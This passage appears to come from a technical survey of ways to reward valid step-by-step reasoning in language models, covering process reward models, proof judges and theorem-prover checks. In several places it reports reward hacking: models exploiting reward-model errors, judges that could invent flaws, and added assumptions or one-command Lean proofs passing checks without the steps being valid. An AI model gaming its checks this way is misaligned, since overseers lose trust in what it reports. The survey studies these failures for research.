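A few months later, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2023) argued in *Enhancing Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models to Facilitate Legal Applications* that human feedback can teach a model to satisfy users at the expense of facts and logic. They proposed Reinforcement Learning from Logical Feedback (RLLF), which would train the reward model on both human ratings and the conclusions that a logic engine, such as one for the programming language Prolog, derives from facts and rules. An adjustable weight would balance user satisfaction against logical accuracy, and the language model would learn from the combined reward.

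The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. It does not specify whether the engine should judge each step or the whole response. Much of it discusses which formal language would suit the engine. Language models have seen a lot of Prolog, which should help them write it, but they make syntax errors such as leaving out a closing bracket. Prolog also assumes that anything it cannot prove is false, so if a legal rule does not settle a question, the engine will tend to answer "no" when the correct verdict is that nothing follows.

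Nguyen and Satoh (2024), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in LLM using Soft RLLF*, tested a much simpler version. They replaced the logic engine with BERT, a small language model trained on 480,000 synthetic reasoning examples. It was right on 93% of that dataset's test examples. They then had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, negate each sentence it received. BERT scored how well the result negated the original, and this score was the reward.

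After reinforcement learning and further training on 10,000 sentence pairs, GPT-2 correctly classified whether one sentence negated another in 56.7% of 360 test pairs. A version without the reinforcement learning scored 50.6%, and guessing would score 50%. The two versions differ by 22 pairs, and the improvement could come partly from familiarity with the test sentences, which were used in the reinforcement learning without their correct labels.

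The experiment offers very little evidence about the original proposal. It used no logic engine, human ratings or chains of reasoning, so it could not show whether logical feedback makes the steps of an argument more valid.

### Step scores as rewards

Unlike Lightman and colleagues' work, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) used reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues first trained two small reward models on PRM800K, one to score each step and one to score the whole solution. They then used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K and MATH.

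The effect depended on how Pan and colleagues combined the step scores. Rewarding each solution by its highest step score raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33% relative to the starting model. Multiplying the scores also helped, but taking their mean or minimum did not. On MATH, every version of the step reward lowered accuracy, while the whole-solution reward raised it by about 18%. Pan and colleagues suggest that their reward model may have been too small for the harder problems.

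The maximum step score is a strange choice if the aim is valid reasoning, because a solution with one good step and nine bad ones can earn full marks. The minimum is much closer to a test of validity, but it depends entirely on the reward model's lowest step score, which may often be wrong if the model is unreliable.

The experiment provides limited evidence about step feedback. The language model received the combined score at the end of its response, so the reward did not identify which steps were good. The whole-solution reward model was trained to predict whether a solution contained an incorrect step, not whether its answer was correct, so the experiment did not compare step feedback with an ordinary outcome reward. Pan and colleagues measured only final answers. The language model was also very weak, answering at most 2.6% of questions correctly in extra runs that used problems from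 just one of the two datasets.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common automatic alternative, used by the method Math-Shepherd. A program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and checks the results against an answer key, so people don't have to label the steps. The step's label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If six out of eight do, the label is 0.75.

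*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a more efficient search to produce over 1.5 million such labels without human annotators. A process reward model trained on them, combined with voting among many solutions, raised the score of Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems. Like Lightman's result, this gain came from choosing among answers, and voting alone would produce part of it.

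A label of this kind estimates how useful a step is to the model that completes the solution, not whether the step is valid. In the question about Alex, suppose a solution starts with "Alex is not a manager, so he must be an engineer". Almost every completion will reach the correct answer, that he has access, so the invalid step gets a label close to 1. A valid first step, such as "Alex is an engineer, so he is an engineer or a manager", gets a lower label if the model sometimes denies the antecedent later.

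These are the same chances of success that determine the task-advantage ratio. In the earlier example of a model that takes the valid step 20% of the time, rollouts would label the valid first step 0.2 and the shortcut 0.4. A reward based on these labels would reinforce the shortcut, as an outcome reward does. Rollout labels help locate the steps that affect the answer, but they can't correct an outcome reward that favors invalid reasoning. The problem is smaller when wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers, or when a stronger model completes the solutions.

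Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models have had limited success in training because they measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. That is a fair description of rollout labels, but not of labels like those in PRM800K, for which people judged the steps themselves.

### Why DeepSeek chose outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first openly released reasoning models, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons:

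- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps.
- The model in training learns to exploit the process reward model's mistakes. Retraining the process reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

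The third problem arises because a process reward model only predicts whether a step is correct, whereas a program can check it, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale training the benefits did not justify the extra computation. The team added that its failure did not prove the approach could not work.

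DeepSeek used an outcome reward for mathematics, and the resulting model solved 79.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition on the first attempt. This is strong evidence that a developer can get very good answers without step feedback. The score is a poor measure of whether the steps were valid. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it was too difficult to determine whether they were correct.

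### Judges that reason before scoring

Early process reward models output a score immediately after reading a step. Many newer ones first write an analysis, which lets them redo a calculation or look for a counterexample. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this approach to GenPRM, a 2025 model that explains its assessment before labelling a step as correct or incorrect. The judges that Fan and colleagues trained with an outcome reward also write an analysis first.

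*GPRM* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the steps after the one it is judging. It gives each step a single verdict after checking whether the step is logically and computationally correct, whether it helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. Only the first check concerns validity, so the judge could reject a valid step because it doesn't help solve the problem. The judge also needs a complete solution before it can assess any step, which makes it slower to use when a model is searching for its next step.

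*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids labels altogether by turning a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions into a separate process reward model. This removes the cost of annotation, but the resulting judge seems likely to miss the same errors as the original model.

### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers usually test these judges on ProcessBench, where the judges look for the first incorrect step in solutions to mathematics problems. The first error is the natural target because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text, and treats everything after such a step as tainted. This definition covers some valid steps as well as invalid ones, since a valid step from a false premise can have a false conclusion.

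As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on solutions with and without an error. The main score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its average accuracy is 50% but its F1 is zero.

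Judges trained on step labels still have an advantage on this test. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model trained with large-scale step feedback. A judge trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. But a good score on familiar problems may not carry over to harder ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites the ProcessBench study, which found that process reward models typically did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models did better when prompted to check each step.

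Pandit and colleagues built a much harder test from 80 recent problems in mathematics olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of those solutions. A step received credit only if it was correct and sufficiently justified. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect, even if it followed validly from that mistake.

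| Judge (F1, out of 100) | First error | Each step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.5 | 18.4 | 28.2 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell by more than half from the 78.3 it got at finding the first error on ProcessBench. Weak judges failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. If such a judge supplied the rewards in training, it would give high scores to most invalid steps.

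Chen, Zhou and Zhang used GPT-OSS-120B to judge reasoning on ProverQA. Its errors on olympiad proofs are a reason for some caution about their figures, although such proofs are much harder to check than short logic problems. These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher, but the solutions they would have to check have also become more sophisticated.

The labels also show that deductive reliability is hard to achieve. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

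### Judging whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so training a model to write proofs requires judging the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that reads a whole proof written in ordinary mathematical language, lists any problems and gives a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 that it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 that it has a fatal flaw.

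Shao and colleagues began with proofs that mathematicians had scored on this scale. The judge's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. A judge could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained a second judge to check whether the problems the first one listed were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the first judge's reward by the second's rating. The average quality of the first judge's analyses, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

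The model that writes the proofs also has to review its own work. It gives its proof a score, and its reward combines two parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its review

If a proof has a fatal flaw, the model receives no reward when it rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 when it describes the flaw accurately and scores the proof 0. A correct proof with an accurate review receives the full reward of 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

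As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the judge needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the judge analyze each proof many times and used further checks to confirm the problems it reported. A proof received the lowest score given by any analysis if enough of the analyses giving that score were confirmed, and a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

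The judge assesses validity by looking for faulty steps, but GRPO receives only one number for the whole response, so this is not step feedback in the strict sense. A proof with one bad step loses credit for its good steps too. The model can still learn where it went wrong through its written review, which earns a separate part of the reward.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs, so the result does not depend on the model's own judge. But they checked only the highest-scoring proof for each problem, from a search that started with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues used their own judge to score single attempts at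 91 easier problems, and it rated their model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had been trained to score well with that judge, so this comparison is weaker evidence that its proofs were more often valid.

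## Translating ordinary-language steps for a theorem prover

Theorem provers can replace trained judges, but they only accept formulas, and models mostly reason in ordinary prose. Another language model therefore has to translate the prose into formulas, a step researchers call autoformalisation. The prover's verdict on a formula applies to the original sentence only if the translation is accurate.

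In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2026) used such verdicts to choose training data. They took about 6,000 problems from eight datasets, including ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProverQA, and collected eight responses to each, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o. Each step in a response had three parts: the premises it used, any unstated assumptions, and a conclusion.

### One step from prose to verdict

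In one example from Xu and colleagues, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the model concludes that a man is public speaking. A prover cannot accept this step as it stands, because the premise does not state that giving a speech involves speaking. Even "dad" and "father" are unrelated terms in a prover unless a rule links them. Xu and colleagues therefore prompt the model to write down the background assumptions that a human reader would take for granted, which they call "soft unification". Here the model adds that anyone who gives a speech is speaking.

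A language model then translates the step for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software that mechanically checks proofs in a formal language. The translation follows a method from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, which treats each verb as an event with participants. Leaving out the party, the premise becomes:

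Man(x) ∧ Speech(y) ∧ Gives(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

In words, x is a man, y is a speech, e is an act of giving, x does the giving, and y is the thing given. The added assumption becomes an axiom, which Isabelle accepts without proof:

for all x, y, e₁, e₂: Someone(x) ∧ Speech(y) ∧ Gives(e₁) ∧ Agent(e₁, x) ∧ Patient(e₁, y) → Speaking(e₂) ∧ Agent(e₂, x)

The conclusion becomes a statement to prove, namely that some man is the agent of some act of speaking.

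The proof fails because the axiom applies to anything that is "someone", and no formula states that a man is someone. The language model receives Isabelle's error message and rewrites the assumption to state that a man who gives a speech is public speaking. Isabelle then accepts the step.

The printed formulas also contain two translation errors. The statement to prove is only that a man is speaking, with "in public" left out. The axiom covers every e₂, so it implies that if someone gives a speech, every event is an act of speaking by that person. Isabelle can't detect either error because it checks only the formulas, not whether they match the English.

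A proof may fail because of a bad translation rather than bad reasoning. Quan and colleagues used a cycle of translation, proof and revision to repair explanations in existing datasets. In up to ten rounds, GPT-4 raised the share of explanations that Isabelle could prove from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, where each explanation is one sentence, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, where explanations have up to 16 sentences. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, could repair only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations. That figure rose to 65% when GPT-4 did the translating and Llama 2 still did the revising.

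### How LogicReward scores a response

LogicReward gives each step a score for its premises and a score for its logic. For the premises, it compares each sentence that the step uses as a premise with every premise of the problem. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how close the numerical representations of two sentences are:

premise validity = average, over the step's premise sentences, of the highest similarity to any given premise

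A premise copied from the problem scores 1, and an invented one usually scores less. The measure is rough because a sentence and its negation can have similar representations. A step that correctly builds on an earlier conclusion may also score lower, since the comparison covers only the original premises. The comparison excludes the added assumptions.

The logic score has three cases:

- It is 1 if Isabelle can parse the translation and proves the conclusion.
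- It is 0 if Isabelle can parse the translation but the proof fails.
- If Isabelle can't parse the translation, it is the model's own confidence, meaning the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its conclusion.

Each step's score is the average of its premise and logic scores, and the response's reasoning score is the average of its step scores. The combined score weights the reasoning score and the final answer equally, with the answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

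The table shows the scores for a single-step response, assuming the step copies its premise exactly and the model's confidence is 0.9.

| Isabelle's result | Logic score | Combined score, correct answer | Combined score, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Parsed but not proved | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Not parsed | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.475 |

A step that Isabelle can't parse scores almost as high as a proved one, and far higher than one it parses but can't prove. But a model can be confident in a fallacy. Averaging also hides errors. If a response has a correct answer and ten steps, nine of them perfect and one with a failed proof, its combined score is still 0.975.

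The third case was common. Xu and colleagues report how often Isabelle could parse and prove the reasoning at each stage:

| Stage | Parsed | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Without added assumptions | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| With added assumptions | 39.5% | 27.3% |
| After refinement with error messages | 72.6% | 50.8% |

Before refinement, the logic score came from the model's confidence about 60% of the time. Refinement reduced this to 27%, but Xu and colleagues refined only two randomly chosen responses to each problem.

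Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the highest-scoring response to each problem, then used DPO with that response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They did not use online reinforcement learning, explaining that the slow checking would make it take longer. The models therefore could not learn by trial and error that unparseable steps score well, although the selection of training data may still have favored such steps.

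### Results on the eight datasets

Xu and colleagues tested the models on up to 300 new questions from each of the eight datasets. They report that average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.4% for Llama and from 82.3% to 85.5% for Qwen3. These averages do not match the results printed for the individual datasets. The unweighted means of those results rise from 61.1% to 68.9% for Llama and from 81.2% to 86.9% for Qwen3, so the gain is smaller than reported for Llama and larger for Qwen3. The paper describes no weighting that would explain the difference.

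The discrepancy matters most in the comparison with other rewards. Xu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on responses chosen in three other ways: by Nemotron-70B-Reward, a trained reward model that scored each step; by average token probability; and by GPT-4o, which picked the best and worst responses.

| Reward used to choose the training data | Reported average | Plain mean of the eight results |
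|---|---|---|
| LogicReward | 71.4% | 68.9% |
| Trained reward model | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Confidence | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| No further training | 60.4% | 61.1% |

LogicReward's lead over the trained reward model shrinks from 5.4 points to 1.5, or at most 37 questions out of 2,400. Such a small lead could be due to chance. LogicReward did better on five of the eight datasets, but on ProofWriter it scored 48.4% against 59.1%, barely above the untrained model's 48.0%. The comparison may also favor LogicReward because its training data included the refined responses, whereas the training data for the other rewards appears to have come only from the original ones.

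The logic score made a larger difference in the ablation, where Xu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. Without it, the average fell from 71.4% to 62.5%. Removing the premise score reduced the average to 66.7%, removing DPO to 65.5%, and removing supervised fine-tuning to 48.5%. Training on responses chosen only for their correct answers gave 59.6%, no better than the untrained model. The paper gives only averages for these versions, so readers can't recompute them, but the drop of about nine points without the logic score is larger than the discrepancies in the other averages.

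To see whether the reasoning itself was better, Xu and colleagues read 100 responses with correct answers. They called a response faithful if it had no flaw such as an invalid inference, a missing step or an unsupported assumption. The LogicReward model's responses were faithful 68% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Even if each figure comes from 100 responses, the lead over Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. They did not read responses from the models trained with the other rewards, so the comparison cannot show that Isabelle's verdicts caused the improvement.

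*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released Llama version of LogicReward on eight datasets, six of which it had been trained on. It answered 43.4% of questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for the original Llama model. On e-SNLI it scored 1.6%, far below chance, which suggests that the test often failed to recognize its answers. LogicReward trains models to put the final answer in plain square brackets, and Hu and colleagues looked mainly for a different format. But the model also did worse than the original on six of the other seven datasets.

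Their check of the steps should depend less on the answer format. Z3 failed to verify 40.9% of the LogicReward model's steps and 41.7% of the original model's. This does not refute the earlier results, which used a different translation model and Isabelle instead of Z3, but it is no evidence that the training made steps more valid.

### Assumptions that make a bad inference valid

Adding assumptions until a proof succeeds can make any inference valid. For example, adding "if P, then C" makes C follow from P. The revised assumption about the man's speech has almost exactly this form. It is reasonable, but Isabelle would also have accepted an absurd one.

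Isabelle can prove the invalid step "Alex is not a manager, so he must be an engineer" with the added assumption that everyone who is not a manager is an engineer. The step's only premise is copied from the problem, so its premise score is 1. The step also leads to the correct answer, so LogicReward gives the response full marks if Isabelle also proves the other steps from copied premises.

Making an assumption explicit is still useful, because a reader can see it and reject it. But a step can be valid even if its assumption is false. The error has then moved from the inference into the premises, where the prover can't check for it.

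The effect is visible in LogicReward's scores. Responses with wrong answers can't score above 0.5, and responses with correct answers can't score below it. Xu and colleagues report that refinement noticeably increased the share of responses scoring between 0.25 and 0.5, so it raised the reasoning scores of many chains that led to wrong answers. Some steps in these chains may have needed only a harmless assumption, but each chain must contain at least one invalid step, false premise or false assumption.

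Quan and colleagues had people read the explanations that their system had repaired, and the readers found few bad assumptions. All the explanations for e-SNLI and WorldTree agreed with common sense. On QASC, a set of science questions, about 2% contained a false statement, such as that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is wrong about snakes. Few explanations merely repeated the premise and conclusion. For the science questions, however, the system was always given the correct answer to explain. True assumptions are much easier to find for a true conclusion than for a false one, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when a model is used to justify a wrong answer.

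*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the added premises more carefully. The system translates each step of a chain of thought for Z3, which tests it against everything established so far. If the step neither follows from this nor contradicts it, a language model looks for supporting premises in the problem, in any source documents or in common sense. The system discards premises that contradict what it has established. A language model can then judge whether the rest are acceptable.

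A consistency check of this kind catches some bad assumptions. Suppose a model infers that Alex lacks access because he is not a manager, and adds the assumption that only managers have access. This contradicts the premises that Alex is an engineer and that engineers have access. A check that includes those premises will detect the contradiction, but VeriCoT compares a new premise only with what the chain has already established. The assumption that everyone who isn't a manager is an engineer contradicts nothing, so it passes even if the check includes those premises.

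Feng and colleagues' main example has the same weakness. In one reasoning step, a child called Charlie, born in 2005, is said to be at most 18 in 2023. The system supports this with the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the incorrect claim that Charlie is at most 15 would contradict this rule, but it would not, because the rule sets only an upper limit. An invented rule that subtracts three more years would be consistent with everything established and would prove the false claim. Only the language model that judges premises could reject this rule.

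That judge accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. The rejected ones matter because nearly every successful check relies on added premises. On ProofWriter, 45.2% of chains passed with added premises and 3.3% passed without them. On tax-law questions from the SARA dataset, the figures were 15.2% and 0.6%.

Chains that passed had correct answers more often than chains overall, which suggests that the added premises did not mostly let bad reasoning through. On ProofWriter, 94.1% of the chains that passed had correct answers, compared with 75.8% of all chains. The difference was smaller on SARA (87.0% against 80.0%) and on the biomedical questions of BioASQ (84.3% against 81.4%), where chains rely more on outside knowledge. Correct answers are only indirect evidence that the steps were valid.

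Hu and colleagues add a rule against taking an assumption from the question, which stops a model from assuming what it has to prove. They also require a step's premises and assumptions to be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which models write their own formal statements, likewise excludes conclusions drawn from contradictory premises. Hu and colleagues still use a language model to judge whether an assumption is plausible, and they instruct it to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts.

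### Using a prover while the model answers

LogicReward uses the prover only to prepare training data, so nothing checks the model's reasoning after training. Other systems run the prover each time someone asks a question.

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) have a language model translate the whole problem and a solver work out the answer, so the model doesn't have to reason in steps. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on FOLIO to 78.9%, from 70.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. On PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic problems, it lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 83.2%.

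The solver's answer is guaranteed to follow from the formulas. But the solver could run GPT-4's formulas for only 79.9% of the FOLIO problems and 32.6% of a set of questions from law school admission tests. For the rest, Logic-LM falls back on an ordinary chain of thought, which has no such guarantee. Formulas that run can also be wrong, for example because the model confused "above" with "below". Letting GPT-4 correct its formulas using error messages raised the share that ran on FOLIO to 85.8%, but accuracy on those problems did not improve.

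Ali and colleagues describe LINC, another system from 2023, as taking a similar approach with first-order logic and a theorem prover. LINC also lets the model translate the full question freely, so the formulas may be malformed.

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) prevent malformed formulas by restricting what the model can write. Their system, LogicGuide, lets the model write freely until it opens a formal block. When the model states a premise in the block, LogicGuide allows only well-formed formulas. When the model draws an inference, a prover called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model must choose one. The model then restates the conclusion in prose. Without the restrictions on premises, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote malformed formulas in 11.5% of problems.

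Every formal inference in LogicGuide is therefore valid relative to the model's translation of the premises. Mistranslations usually left the model unable to reach a conclusion, and it formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because it had left out a "not". In 78% of cases where no inference was left to draw, the models said they could not answer. Without the system, they usually guessed. But a model can still choose valid inferences that don't help answer the question, and the system does not check the prose around the formal steps.

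| System | What a model translates | What is guaranteed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM and LINC | The whole problem | The solver's answer follows from the formulas | The translation |
| LogicGuide | The premises and the goal | Each formal inference follows from the translated premises | The translation and the prose |
| VeriCoT | Each step and any added premises | The translated steps of a chain that passes follow from the premises it collected | The translation and the added premises |
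| LogicReward | Each step in the training data | Nothing about the trained model's new responses | Any new step |

### Training on reasoning that passed the check

Poesia and colleagues also used LogicGuide to produce training data. They had LLaMA 13B solve 200 true-or-false problems from PrOntoQA, fine-tuned it on its own successful solutions, and repeated the process once. Fine-tuning on all solutions that reached a correct answer without LogicGuide did not meaningfully improve the model. When the model used LogicGuide but could still guess at the end, fine-tuning on its solutions with correct answers raised accuracy on new problems from 72% to 80% after one round. Keeping only solutions in which formal inferences established the answer removed lucky guesses and raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

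Some of the benefit remained when the prover was no longer available. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions and tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of reasoning questions from standardized exams. It scored 65% after fine-tuning on guided solutions, 58.3% after fine-tuning on unguided ones and 52.5% without fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,200 reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then trained it with DPO on about 900 pairs of chains in which one passed VeriCoT's check and the other failed.

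| Training | ProofWriter: correct | ProofWriter: passed | BioASQ: correct | BioASQ: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random chains | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed, then DPO | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Training the model only on chains that passed improved its answers but did not make its own chains more likely to pass. Its pass rate rose only when DPO training included failed chains as well. Feng and colleagues also tried DAPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, in runs marked as lasting four steps. Adding VeriCoT's verdict to a reward for correct answers raised the pass rate by about two points on each dataset and accuracy by about one. Because VeriCoT was used both in the reward and to measure the pass rate, some of the increase in pass rate may come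 from chains that are merely easier to translate.

Hu and colleagues directly compared the two uses of a prover. Their system, LogicTrack, checks each step as the model writes it. If a step scores too low, the model receives an explanation and tries again. After two failed attempts, the system accepts the best one so that the response can continue. They also fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples from this process, some of which show a failed step followed by a correction. The fine-tuned models then worked without the prover.

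| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.1% | 41.7% |
| With checks while answering | 56.8% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuned on checked reasoning | 68.1% | 43.2% |

The last figure in the table is the plain mean of the results for the eight datasets. Checking during use more than halved the share of unverified steps but barely changed the answers. Fine-tuning greatly improved the answers but did not make the steps more likely to pass. For another model, Mistral 7B, it increased the share of unverified steps from 38% to 46%.

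The comparison is somewhat biased toward checking during use, because the same kind of check both filtered and measured those steps. The fine-tuned models may also be scored lower for failed steps that they later correct, as their training examples taught them to do. Even so, Hu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that a model trained on checked reasoning will keep to valid steps without the prover.

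## Training models to write steps that a prover can check

LogicReward, VeriCoT and LogicTrack need a language model to translate prose into formulas, and they use the prover mainly to choose training data or to check answers. Two systems from 2026 avoid this translation. They use problems that include a formula for every premise, and the model being trained writes each of its conclusions as a formula too. A prover can then check the steps directly, and quickly enough to supply rewards during online reinforcement learning.

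PRoSFI ("Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates"), a system by Chen, Zhou and Zhang (March 2026), gives one reward to the whole response. PROOF-R1, by Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), scores each step separately.

### Steps as records

A model trained with PRoSFI first reasons in prose and then lists its steps as short records. Each record has four fields:

- an identifier
- the step's dependencies, meaning the premises and earlier steps that it uses
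- one conclusion, as a formula
- the rule of logic that the step applies

A step can have at most four dependencies, which keeps it small. The last record must match one of the answer options.

In one problem, the trained model had to decide whether the statement "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true. The relevant premises are that Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for her principles (h1), that she has moral courage (h3), and that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h4). The model wrote two records, shown here with the formulas in English.

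| Identifier | Dependencies | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Hattie stands up for her principles | Universal instantiation + modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | h1, s1 | It is not the case that Hattie does not gain community respect | Modus ponens |

A program turns each record into a small problem for a prover such as Z3, which checks whether the dependencies imply the conclusion. The model doesn't have to write a proof. The check ignores the name of the rule, so the first record passes even though it names two rules instead of the one required.

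### One reward for the whole response

PRoSFI has four levels of reward:

- 1.0 if the answer is correct and the prover verifies every step
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but at least one step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 for anything else

GRPO then compares the rewards within each group of responses. The table applies this to the four earlier responses about whether Alex has access, assuming that the model also writes their steps as records.

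| Response | Advantage with outcome reward | PRoSFI reward | Advantage with PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps, correct answer | +1 | 1.0 | +1.69 |
| "Not a manager, so he must be an engineer", correct answer | +1 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| "Not a manager, so he lacks access" | −1 | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| Valid first step, then the same fallacy | −1 | 0.1 | −0.74 |

The second response is now slightly discouraged, because the first response in the group is fully valid and earned a higher reward. Without the first response, the second would have the highest reward and an advantage of +1.41. PRoSFI therefore discourages lucky answers only on problems where the model sometimes writes a fully verified response. On other problems, it works much like an outcome reward. PRoSFI still discourages the valid first step in the fourth response.

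Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 769 ProverQA problems they had used for the outcome reward. ProverQA has a formula for every premise because Qi and colleagues generated its problems with a prover. Training took about 14 hours on eight GPUs. On the hard problems, 93.0% of the responses were correct, compared with 91.3% for the outcome reward, and 76.1% were both correct and valid, compared with 22.0%. The share of correct answers that came with valid reasoning rose from 24% to about 82%.

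The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the model trained on outcomes wrote only prose. Writing each conclusion as a formula may itself prevent some errors. Many of the outcome-trained model's mistakes came from the everyday meanings of words, such as treating "not self-centered" as "selfless", and writing them as formulas gives no reason to connect the two. According to the paper, both models received the premises as formulas, but its example prompt for the outcome reward contains only English. A model that wrote records but received only an outcome reward would have been a better control.

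The 76.1% also depends on GPT-OSS-120B, the language model that judged the reasoning. Chen, Zhou and Zhang read ten of the PRoSFI model's responses to check its verdicts. Five contained an invalid deduction, three were entirely correct, and two were sound apart from small slips (an unnecessary premise and a wrong rule name). They found the judge slightly too strict, so the 76.1% may be a little low. But if 76.1% were valid, one would expect only two or three invalid responses in ten, so the ten may not be a random sample of responses to the hard problems.

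A response can earn the full reward despite an error in its prose, since the records may not cover everything the prose says. Still, the reward tracked the judge's verdicts much more closely than the correctness of the answer did. After training, a developer can also use the records to sample several responses and keep one that passes the prover's check. The share of valid reasoning rose steadily as Chen, Zhou and Zhang sampled more responses.

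### Why asking for Lean proofs failed

Chen, Zhou and Zhang first tried having the model write complete proofs for Lean, a proof assistant, right after its prose. They used the same reward levels. After training, only 13.8% of responses to the hard problems earned the full reward.

Few of the proofs compiled, meaning that Lean could process them without errors. Those that did often consisted of one general command, such as "simp", which has Lean simplify the statement automatically. Such a proof can succeed even if the written steps are wrong, so it doesn't check them.

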